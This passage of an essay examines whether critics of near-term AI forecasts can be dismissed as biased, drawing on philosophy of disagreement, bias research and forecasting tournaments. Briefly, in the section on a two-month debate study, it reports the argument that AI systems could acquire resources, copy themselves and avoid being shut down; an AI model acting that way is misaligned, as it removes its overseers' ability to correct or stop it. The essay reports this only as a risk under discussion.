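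C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, named a common version of this fallacy in his essay "Bulverism", which the Wade Center (2022) discusses in a podcast on obstacles to honest discussion. The imaginary Ezekiel Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "You only say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone, since he can assume his opponent is wrong and explain the error. Lewis thought that one has to show that someone is wrong before explaining why. If a man calculates that he has a lot of money in the bank, someone has to check his arithmetic to find out whether this is wishful thinking, because studying his psychology won't show it. If the arithmetic is wrong, his wishes may then help to explain the mistake.

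Lewis also pointed out that both sides can use Bulver's method. One person can say that Christians believe because it comforts them, and another that atheists disbelieve because they would rather not have a judge. On Amor Mundi, Prisco suggested that the critics were afraid of slipping back into religion, and jimf attributed advocates' views to hopes of immortality. Either explanation might be true, but neither could show that anyone was wrong about AI.

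Lewis's rule is too strict for everyday use, though. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, observes that people can't check everything they hear, so they use signs of bias to decide quickly what to leave aside. That is a reasonable way to choose what to read, but not to judge whether a review they have already read is right.

### A worked example

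Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the group's main report has a particular flaw, such as counting one experiment twice. An unbiased critic would report the flaw with probability 0.8 if it were there and 0.1 if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, her report should raise the reader's probability to about 0.77:

0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.77

Now suppose the critic dislikes the group so much that she would report the flaw with probability 0.9 whether or not it existed. Her report is equally likely either way, so it should neither raise nor lower the reader's estimate of 0.3.

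The reader then opens the group's report and looks for the flaw, using a check that gives the right answer 95% of the time.

| Reader's probability that the flaw exists | Unbiased critic | Critic who accuses regardless |
|---|---|---|
| After the critic's report | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| After a check that finds the flaw | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| After a check that finds no flaw | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Before the reader checks for the flaw, the critic's bias changes the probability that the flaw is real by 0.47. Once the reader has found the flaw, the bias changes that probability by less than 0.1. If a second, independent check also found it, the reader should be more than 99% sure the flaw is real, whether or not the critic is biased.

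Few critics are as bad as this one. Suppose doubt makes a critic too quick to see the flaw, so that she reports it with probability 0.95 if it is there and 0.5 if it isn't. Her report should raise the reader's probability that the flaw exists to about 0.45, so it deserves some weight, but less than a neutral critic's. Her silence is stronger evidence than a neutral critic's. If she looks for the flaw and doesn't report it, the reader's probability should fall to about 0.04, compared with 0.09 for the neutral critic. For the same reason, an advocate's admission that advocates have been careless deserves more weight than most of what advocates say about themselves.

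### When an argument makes its author irrelevant

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), one of the best-known advocates, explains why checking makes so much difference in *Argument Screens Off Authority*. He compares a famous geologist with a teenage delinquent who makes an equally surprising statement about rocks. Someone who hears only the two statements should trust the geologist far more. But if both give equally good technical arguments, with references that check out, and the listener can follow them, the listener should trust the geologist at most slightly more.

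In probability theory, one fact "screens off" another from a question if, once you know the first, the second tells you nothing more about the answer. Suppose a sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, the pavement is slippery 90% of the time that it runs, and nothing else makes the pavement slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should give a slippery pavement a probability of 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night should not change that, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Ideally, the truth affects what experts believe only through the evidence and arguments for it, so a person who already has those learns little from the experts' opinion. In the worked example, a perfect check would screen off the critic's bias, while a check that is right 95% of the time still leaves the small gap between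 0.98 and 0.89.

The blogger Zack Davis (2025) applies the idea to criticism in *Critic Contributions Are Logically Irrelevant*. Davis had published a post proposing a way to measure the size of continuous functions, and a commenter pointed out that for some functions the answer would be infinity, which isn't a number. Davis argues that the correction would have been just as good from someone who had never been to school, or from a program that typed random characters and happened to produce it. But Davis adds that authorship matters while readers are still unsure whether a comment is right, and that nobody would let the random program comment on their blog because nearly everything it wrote would be gibberish.

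By this reasoning, an advocate who understands the objection about the survey can learn almost nothing more from the critic's 2%. But the reasoning has several limits.

Most readers can't check what the computer scientist heard in a private conversation, and they won't read 40 papers. They also can't always tell whether they have understood an argument. One of Yudkowsky's commenters, who had listened to a lot of cranks, warned that popular cranks often explain things better than experts do, and that the cranks' audiences wrongly think they can follow the technical details. Yudkowsky himself accepts that experts are more likely to know about evidence on the other side, and that judging a step in an argument may take intuitions that come only from decades of experience. Another commenter objected that people who argue in public often give only a small fraction of what convinced them.

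A critic can also mislead readers with true statements by choosing what to criticize. Ballantyne compares this with an attorney who finds experts for one side of a case. A juror has reason to discount their testimony even if each expert is honest, because the attorney wouldn't have called those who disagreed. Similarly, if the computer scientist checks 20 of the group's claims and writes only about the one that was false, a reader can confirm that it was false but won't learn that the other 19 were fine. Her low opinion of the group may have influenced what she left out.

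The calculation also assumed that the reader's mistakes are independent of the critic's. A reader who shares her doubts may see the same imaginary flaw, and then 0.89 is too high. Someone with a different view of AI would provide a better check.

Finally, a commenter on Davis's post argued that criticism is often easy to produce and hard to evaluate, so people reasonably want some sign that a critic's claims are worth checking. A critic's record of careful work is a much better sign than her forecast for AI, especially if her objection has nothing to do with when human-level AI will arrive.

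### Disagreement between equals

The group may read the review carefully, understand it and still think it is wrong. Philosophers have written a lot about what people should do in this position, particularly when they disagree with an epistemic peer, someone about as well informed as they are and about as likely to judge the question correctly.

The philosopher David Christensen (2014), in *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, contrasts two cases. In the first, two friends who have been equally good at dividing restaurant bills in their heads for years disagree about whether each share is $43 or $45. The friend who got $43 should become much less sure of it, and it would be silly to argue that the other must have made a mistake because the answer is $43. In the second, someone at a music contest thinks that Kirsten played much better than Aksel, and the man in the next seat, who turns out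 to be Aksel's father, thinks the opposite. Here it is fine to discount the disagreement, because parents tend to overrate their children, and one can know this without having heard either child play.

Both verdicts rest on a principle called Independence, which Christensen sets out in detail in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*. When people decide how much weight to give someone's disagreement about a claim, they shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind their own view of it. Double counting breaks this rule because it uses a level of trust that the disagreement has already lowered. But Independence requires more than avoiding double counting. The arithmetic took the computer scientist's 2% for granted, whereas a peer's disagreement is a reason to ask whether she misread the evidence in reaching it.

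The group member believes that his group reasons well, and the critic denies it. If he discounts her denial because he thinks she is wrong about AI, he is relying on the group's case for near-term AI, which is the reasoning she criticised. This is like defending an answer of $43 by saying that the answer is $43. He would have an independent reason to discount her criticism if she had misquoted the group or worked for an organisation that competed with it for grants. By the same principle, she can't dismiss his reply by saying that only a poor reasoner would expect human-level AI within ten years.

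### Opponents who disagree about almost everything

Independence is easiest to apply when two people agree about everything except the point at issue. The philosopher Adam Elga (2007) described a harder case, which Christensen discusses. Ann and Beth disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible and about many related moral, religious and factual questions. If Ann sets aside only her reasoning about abortion, she still thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so she doesn't regard Beth as a peer. If she also sets aside her reasoning about those questions, Elga thinks she has too little left to form a definite opinion of Beth's judgement. Beth is in the same position, so neither has independent grounds for calling the other a peer.

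Disputes about AI can look much like this. Suppose the group member thinks human-level AI is feasible, will come within ten years and could be catastrophic, and the computer scientist rejects all three claims. If he sets aside only his view on timing, he still thinks she is wrong about feasibility and danger. If he sets aside all his views about AI, he also can't rely on his view of who is good at judging it. He might have trusted people who build AI systems, while she might think those people have the most to gain from exaggerating.

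Even so, Elga's conclusion seems too strong here. Christensen doubts that Ann would have nothing left to judge Beth by, since she may still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. Similarly, the group member can check whether the computer scientist's other work is careful and whether she admits mistakes. Opponents in this dispute also tend to agree about more than Ann and Beth do. On Amor Mundi, for example, Utilitarian shared several of Carrico's complaints about transhumanists. And some questions people used to disagree about now have answers, so each side can compare what the other expected with what happened.

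If he still finds no neutral reason to consider her a peer, he may be entitled to keep his own forecast. But he hasn't found a reason to consider her biased either, and the survey objection doesn't depend on any of the three questions they disagree about.

Christensen then imagines a man in a foil hat who says that most people are deluded and that Elvis, appearing in a waffle, told him that only people in foil hats can think straight. The man disputes so much that there is hardly any neutral ground for criticising him. Christensen replies that people need to move towards an opponent's view only as far as they have strong independent reasons to think the opponent likely to be right, and the man has given nobody such reasons. This is sensible, but it means that the more completely a critic rejects a movement's outlook, the less her disagreement has to trouble its members. An insular movement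 could use that as an excuse to ignore all outsiders.

Repeated disagreement can be a reason to trust someone less. Christensen illustrates this with almanacs. Suppose 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, the rest are right only 1% of the time, and you know that yours is a good one. If each entry is simply true or false and the errors are unrelated, finding one disagreement with a stranger's almanac should lower your confidence in your own entry from 98% to about 60%. If you then find a second disagreement, on another entry, your confidence in the first should rise to about 93%, because the stranger probably has one of the bad almanacs.

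The almanac argument works only if the entries are largely independent, and opinions about AI usually aren't. Someone who thinks human-level AI is impossible will also think that it won't come soon and that nobody needs to fear it. Fisher and Severini trace much of the dispute to a single disagreement about how technology changes. So an advocate who decides that a critic is hopeless because they disagree about feasibility, timing and danger may be counting little more than one disagreement three times. The critic may be as reliable as anyone on other subjects.

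### Objections to Independence

Thomas Kelly writes in a summary on his *Online Papers* page that there is good reason to reject Independence. His main argument is in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence* (2010). Two peers consider evidence that supports a probability of 0.2. One reads it correctly and says 0.2, while the other says 0.8. If they give each other's opinions equal weight, both end up at 0.5, as if it made no difference that one of them had been right. Two peers who said 0.7 and 0.9 would settle on 0.8, and their agreement would seem to make this reasonable even though the evidence still supports 0.2. Kelly thinks that what people should believe depends on all their evidence, including both the original evidence and other people's opinions of it.

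This is a useful warning to any group whose members mainly compare forecasts with one another. Christensen replies that splitting the difference is the right response to the disagreement, but that it doesn't excuse the original mistake, and people who misread the evidence at the start still hold a flawed belief. Kelly is surely right that the evidence should go on counting. But the person at 0.8 feels just as sure of having read it correctly, so neither person can use this advice to work out who should move. A third person who has studied the evidence is better placed. If she arrives at 0.2 herself, then finds one peer who agrees and one who doesn't, she should end up somewhere below 0.5.

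Other critics of Independence point to cases where people have good reason to be extremely confident. Suppose the diner works out the $43 on paper, repeats it on a calculator and gets the same answer every time, and the friend, who seems to have been just as careful, still says $45. Most people think the diner needn't become much less confident. Christensen agrees, but says this is because the diner can be sure of not being drunk or joking, and can't be so sure about the friend. In *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, he adds that this defence hardly works for large groups. If ten experts disagree with ten others, one of them may know that she is sober and sincere, but she has no special information about the nine who agree with her. The dispute about AI is also between large groups.

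Philosophers still disagree about these issues. *From Independence to Conciliationism* disputes the inference from Independence to the view that people should move towards their opponents. *More Hope for Conciliationism* lists many other objections to that view, including that it leads to unwanted scepticism. Christensen (2018) acknowledges apparent counterexamples to principles like Independence. In the 3:16 AM interview *Disagreement*, he jokes that he is probably more confident in his own view than the view itself allows, given how many excellent philosophers reject it.

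Regardless of how her disagreement should affect the group member's forecast, "she disagrees with us and we are right, so she must be biased" is a poor argument.

### Four ways to call an opponent biased

Ballantyne calls that argument the Dogmatic Dismissal Strategy. It assumes that the opponent is well informed and able, so only bias could explain her mistake. He objects that it can be used against anyone, including people who know far more about the subject, so a person who used it would never have to change their mind.

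There is better reason to suspect bias when someone ignores conclusive evidence. Some members of the Flat Earth Society, for example, know about the photographs from space and still think the Earth is flat. Anyone who still said that no computer could prove an important theorem would also be ignoring conclusive evidence. The evidence on when AI will do nearly all intellectual work isn't conclusive, although a very low estimate of the chance that this happens soon gets harder to defend as AI improves. A very low estimate also wouldn't show that the computer scientist had misjudged the group's reasoning.

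Another strategy, illustrated by Aksel's father, is to name something that tends to distort judgement and show that it applies to the opponent. Ballantyne adds that this works only if nothing counteracts the distortion. If the father were a professional contest judge trained to avoid favouritism, being Aksel's father might not be enough to discredit him. Similarly, the computer scientist might have asked an advocate to comment on a draft, or changed her mind about AI before when the evidence changed. Ballantyne suspects that people seldom look for such facts about their opponents. They also tend to explain other people's behaviour by character and overlook circumstances, so a cyclist who crashes seems reckless when he was only late for an appointment.

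Another problem with this strategy is that the experiments in the previous section apply to advocates as much as to doubters. If the group member relies on them to discount her review, he has to discount his own reply too. Ballantyne warns that the strategy can backfire in this way.

Ballantyne's last strategy is to reason that one of us is biased and it isn't me. He finds it in the work of the philosopher Richard Fumerton, who thinks he has more self-knowledge than many other academics and can therefore sometimes discount their disagreement. Fumerton concedes that this makes him sound like "a bit of a jerk". He may be right about himself, but most people would say the same about themselves.

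### The bias blind spot

Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross (one of the psychologists behind the death penalty experiment) published the best-known evidence for this in 2002. In their surveys, people said they were less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. In a second study, students compared themselves with their fellow students on several personal qualities, and most rated themselves above average. The researchers then described this common tendency and asked the students who had rated themselves above average how accurate their ratings had been. About 63% said the ratings were accurate, 13% said they had been too modest, and only about a quarter admitted they might have flattered themselves.

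In a third study, students took what they thought was a test of social intelligence and learned that they had done well or badly. Those who had done well thought more highly of the test. The students could see that their partners' opinions of it were self-serving, but considered their own unbiased. Psychologists use the term "bias blind spot" for this tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself.

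Ballantyne gives three reasons why people see bias in others more readily than in themselves. People judge themselves by what they notice in their own minds, where bias usually leaves no trace, but judge others by their behavior. They also assume they see the world as it is, so an informed person who disagrees must be biased. In one study, students thought self-interest had influenced the US president more if they opposed the invasion of Iraq than if they supported it. Finally, people like to think well of themselves. In a survey of college teachers, 94% said their work was above average.

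Knowing what the other person was thinking doesn't remove the blind spot. In some experiments, people read or heard detailed reports of others' thoughts and believed them, but still considered the others more biased than themselves. So if the computer scientist published detailed notes showing how hard she had tried to be fair, the group might well believe them and still call her biased.

Ballantyne compares a person accusing an opponent of bias to a pilot flying a small plane above 10,000 feet. Lack of oxygen at that height damages people's judgement without their noticing, so a pilot who knows this should rely on an oxygen detector rather than her own feeling that she is thinking clearly. Early in the twentieth century, two scientists tested the effect on themselves in a steel chamber. Their colleagues saw that they had turned blue and could hardly stand, but when they let some air in,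 one of the two scientists wrote an indignant note.

There is no instrument for detecting bias. Psychologists recommend arguing against one's first opinion, but warn that people who try hard to do this sometimes become more convinced that they were right. Ballantyne concludes that people can discount their opponents much less often than they would like, and should therefore be less confident in many controversial opinions. He makes an exception for easy cases, such as Aksel's father and climate researchers funded by the oil industry.

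The blind spot is an average tendency, so his conclusion doesn't mean that everyone is equally biased. Some people who think they are fairer than their opponents are right, but they need better evidence for it than the feeling of being fair.

### How a view about AI decides who looks biased

In *Bias*, Kelly gives an explanation of these accusations that doesn't depend on vanity. If bias is a systematic departure from the truth, then what people believe about a subject largely determines who will look biased to them. Suppose the group member gives each of ten future achievements in AI a 60% chance, and the computer scientist gives each a 2% chance. If his figures are right, all ten of hers are too low, and a run of mistakes in one direction looks like bias. His figures look biased to her for the same reason, since by her estimates they are all too high. Both could reason carefully and still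 deduce that the other is biased, without knowing anything about the other's character.

This may explain part of the apparent blind spot, since anyone with firm opinions will tend to see more bias among people who don't share them. It can't explain all of it, because many of the people Pronin and her colleagues surveyed thought they were less biased than others in general, without having any particular disagreement in mind.

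It also means that some accusations of bias contain no new information. If the group member calls the computer scientist biased only because her forecasts are low, he is repeating that his are higher. A reader who has already taken his forecasts into account has no further reason to think less of her. To show that she misjudged the group, he would need evidence about how she read its work. For example, he could give her two equally careful reports, one predicting human-level AI soon and one not, and see whether she finds more faults in the first.

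## What does the evidence show about bias on each side?

Most of the evidence is about forecasts. Doubters have mostly underestimated AI since 2022, while some advocates overestimated it in earlier years. The charge that critics are biased depends on whether doubters misread advocates, and there is much less evidence on that. The best evidence is a study in which 22 people who disagreed about AI's dangers argued for two months. By the end, most could explain the other side's case.

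### Who makes the forecasts

People who expect human-level AI soon have more reason than others to work on it and to talk about it in public. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, explains how this can make a field too optimistic even if all its members are sensible.

Suppose 1,000 equally well-informed people estimate how long human-level AI will take, and their answers range evenly from 10 to 110 years, with a median of 60. If the 200 people with the shortest estimates go to work on human-level AI, the median is 20 in their field and 70 among everyone else, even though nobody has reasoned badly. Selection distorts both groups' medians, but it distorts the smaller group's more. A journalist who asks only people in the field will hear a figure 40 years below the median for all 1,000, while one who asks only outsiders will hear a figure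 10 years above it.

Real forecasts show a similar pattern. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, collected public predictions of human-level AI, and AI Impacts grouped them by type of forecaster in *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. For predictions since 2000, the median date is 2033 for people working on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. It is 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else, but those two groups together had only 12 members.

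Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, considers three explanations for the 18-year gap between the two groups' predictions. People who work on AGI may underestimate how long their own projects will take, as people usually do. They may know something that hasn't reached their colleagues yet. Or optimists may be more likely to choose the field. Grace hoped the spread of dates would show which explanation was right, since overconfidence might shorten every estimate by the same proportion, while selection would make AGI researchers look like the most optimistic AI researchers. All three explanations fitted the data about equally well, though she found it hard to imagine that selection had no effect.

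AI Impacts concluded that experts' dates were probably too early, by something like decades. Progress since then makes that conclusion less convincing. Nobody knows yet whether 2033 is right, but it looks much less extreme than it did in 2015, so the people working on AGI may have known something that others didn't. Selection explains why a group's forecasts differ from other people's, but the group can still be right.

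People who volunteer a date also tend to be more optimistic than people who answer a survey. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, survey answers were up to 23 years later than public statements. Websites where anyone can make a forecast have a similar problem. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that forecasters on one of them, Metaculus, seem unusually interested in AI.

Selection probably affects published criticism too. Someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away has little reason to write about it unless its advocates annoy them, so doubters who publish may be harsher than doubters in general. This is a guess, because AI Impacts collected predictions, not criticism.

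### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts disagreed considerably, and both experts and non-experts most often put AI 15 to 25 years away. Someone who predicts AI in 20 years makes it sound close enough to matter but won't have to answer for the forecast for a long time.

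Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a mistake they made in building and reading a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. A critic therefore can't rely on the result to show that AI researchers have no special knowledge of when AI will arrive.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether advocates are optimistic because they hope AI will save them from death. Critics often suspect this, as jimf did on Amor Mundi. If they are right, people should tend to predict that AI will arrive shortly before they expect to die, a pattern that the writer Kevin Kelly named the Maes-Garreau law. Armstrong and Sotala assumed that everyone would live to 80 and compared the resulting dates of death with the predicted dates for AI. They found no sign that people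 placed AI towards the end of their own lives.

If the law held, a 70-year-old should also expect a much shorter wait than a 30-year-old. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* gives the correlation between age and predicted wait as −0.017, so age accounts for about 0.03% of the variation. This is good evidence against one kind of wishful thinking but not every kind, since a 30-year-old can want AI to arrive in ten years as much as a 70-year-old can.

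### Two sides argue for two months

The Forecasting Research Institute made the most direct comparison of the two sides in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended or approved the specialists in the worried group. The sceptics had all given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100.

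Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency.

These sceptics thought an AI catastrophe was far less likely than the worried participants did, but both groups expected people to build powerful AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, and the median worried participant gave an 88% chance.

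The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median member of the worried group spent 31. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other group. On the calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. They and the researchers came up with about 250 cruxes.

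Few people changed their minds much. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse) by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six members of the worried group lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

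The two sides understood each other fairly well. At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. As reasons for worry, the sceptics listed fast progress, the difficulty of making AI share human goals and the pressure on companies to be careless, all of which the worried group also listed. The one noticeable difference was that the sceptics were much more likely to mention that people should be cautious about very dangerous possibilities even if they are improbable.

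This study is the closest thing to a direct test of whether doubters misread the people they disagree with. One sceptic, whom the researchers call Blake, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.20% and criticised how the worried group discusses the subject, saying it "spends too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity". But Blake could also state the group's case, including the argument that acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to AI systems with very different goals.

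But the researchers chose participants partly for being collaborative and paid them for their time, and moderators stepped in when a discussion became hostile. The researchers themselves also judged the summaries. Some participants still thought the other group had misunderstood them. Three of the 11 worried participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics, and one of the 11 sceptics was dissatisfied with the worried group. So the study shows that doubters can read their opponents fairly under good conditions, but a blogger who is angry with a movement doesn't work under those conditions.

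### Why the gap remained

The two groups didn't disagree mainly about the next few years. The most useful question for resolving their disagreement was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of one worried participant and one sceptic, the researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between their estimates by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. If the answer were yes, the pair would move further apart, because the worried participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly more.

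They disagreed much more about speed. The median worried participant expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances of AI causing at least one of several very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of this disagreement to more general beliefs. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as it was for large mammals on most continents when people arrived. The sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. These beliefs are respectable grounds for disagreeing, although people may hold them for worse reasons. Participants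 also expected to learn a lot from whether people on their own side changed their minds. The study can't show whether this was sensible trust in good judges or a wish to fit in.

### Forecasts from 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute had recruited the sceptics from a larger tournament in 2022, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

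| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The superforecasters had predicted that AI would win the Olympiad gold medal in 2035, and the specialists had predicted 2030.

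Superforecasters were too optimistic about green energy, so they don't underestimate all technology. Specialists were even more optimistic. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

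On all these questions, specialists expected more progress than superforecasters did. This made the specialists more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology, as one might expect if people who are optimistic about a field are more likely to enter it. So specialists' better forecasts of AI don't by themselves show better judgement. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

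The institute also checked whether the most accurate forecasters were more or less worried about catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither advocates nor sceptics can use the results to show that good forecasters agree with them.

### Expert surveys and the new panel

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored a 2016 survey in which AI researchers predicted when AI would reach various milestones. Their predictions were too early for six milestones and too late for six, so their errors didn't lean either way. Only one milestone, beating people at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the range they were 90% sure of.

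The forecasts in a later survey were less accurate. In the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a reader pointed out that researchers surveyed in 2022 had put several milestones about five years away, including some that ChatGPT reached within months. The reader suspected that the 2016 respondents had just been lucky.

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters, who regularly make new forecasts. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported some of their early predictions, including that AI would assist in 18% of American work hours by 2030. By spring 2026 both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts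 and superforecasters update their AI timelines*.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* complains that a blog post about the panel's February 2026 results left out qualifications that were in the full report. The panel had forecast when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but anyone can check its complaint by comparing the post with the report.

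### Todd's scoring of 18 months

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with results up to October 2026. Todd writes about AI and had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
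| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
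| First AI solution to a major unsolved mathematics problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. He thinks company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. "Slightly" is generous, because 18 months is three times as long as they said.

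Todd had forecast most of the questions he discusses himself, in his 2025 article or as a member of the institute's panel, so they aren't a random sample. He is frank about his own mistakes, including giving only a 7% chance of the mathematical breakthrough by the end of 2027. But questions about other topics, such as robots or economic growth, might have produced a different ranking. Todd himself says that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

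The timing of the exercise also matters, because four of the six questions in the table are about the end of 2026 and he scored them in October. A forecast that AI has already passed was too low, but nobody can call a forecast for December too high until December is over. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may yet prove too high. The timing makes underestimates easier to find, but it can't explain a miss as large as 32% against 94%.

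Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed it would settle between the old rate and the new one. He also hadn't realised that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so low scores made AI look further from success than it was. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

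### The milestones of 2007

On Amor Mundi, Utilitarian listed six achievements that might justify serious preparation for AI. jimf agreed that the first four would be "pretty interesting developments".

| Milestone | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Translation better than that of a translator in the top 10% | Probably, for widely used languages |
| Recognising objects better than people do | Yes, on standard tests |
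| Proofs of major open problems that people can follow | Yes |
| Managing all of a patient's treatment, including surgery | No |
| A simulated mouse brain that controls a mouse's body normally | No |
| A learning system that most computer scientists expect to match people at everything within five years | No |

Mathematics is the clearest success. AI has solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in the subject. They are the Riemann hypothesis and the problem Todd mentions, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

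Programs reached the milestone for vision in 2015, when they began to make fewer mistakes than a trained person on ImageNet, a standard test of naming what is in a photograph. Translation is harder to judge. At a yearly contest in 2019, judges preferred one program's English-to-German translations to a professional's, and AI has improved greatly since. But such contests don't compare programs with a large sample of translators, and AI is weaker in languages with little written text.

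AI helps doctors read scans and choose treatments, and a robot has done part of a gallbladder operation on organs from dead pigs without a surgeon guiding it. AI is still far from taking over a patient's whole treatment. Researchers have mapped the connections in about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, but they can't yet replace the brain with a simulation. That is weak evidence about human-level AI, since today's systems don't work by copying brains.

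The last milestone depends on what computer scientists believe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. That was 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before, but the researchers were still far from agreeing that human-level AI was five years away. Utilitarian included this milestone to argue that if people wait until nearly every expert agrees on five years, it will be too late for preparations that take longer.

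AI has reached three of the four achievements that jimf found interesting, and a critic who accepted the list in 2007 should take AI much more seriously now. Utilitarian was cautious in the same thread, correctly calling it extremely unlikely that anyone would build human-level AI within ten years. They still argued for preparing, because companies such as Google and Microsoft might build it within a few decades.

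### What does a wrong forecast prove?

If someone gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, they may still have forecast well, because one in ten such events should happen. Several misses are stronger evidence of poor forecasting, but only if they are independent. If the four AI results in the tournament had been independent, the superforecasters of 2022, treated as a single person, would have given all four together a chance of about 1 in 32,000. The specialists would have given them about 1 in 500.

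But the four results weren't independent. Large language models improved faster than most people expected, which raised the scores on all four tests. If the four results had been certain to occur together or not at all, the chance of all four could have been as high as the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for specialists. The actual chance lies between that figure and the one that assumes independence. The superforecasters did badly, but treating the results as four separate failures exaggerates how badly.

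Repeated misses in one direction are better evidence of bias, especially if people had time to learn from the earlier ones. By the middle of 2025, anyone who followed AI could see that the 2022 forecasts had been too low. Superforecasters on the new panel still underestimated revenue and, by Todd's account, most other things he checked. They may not be the same people who made the 2022 forecasts, and 18 months is a short record. Still, many doubters seem to have been systematically slow to adjust. Todd made similar mistakes at first, but his forecasts are weaker evidence of a lasting bias because he changed his method.

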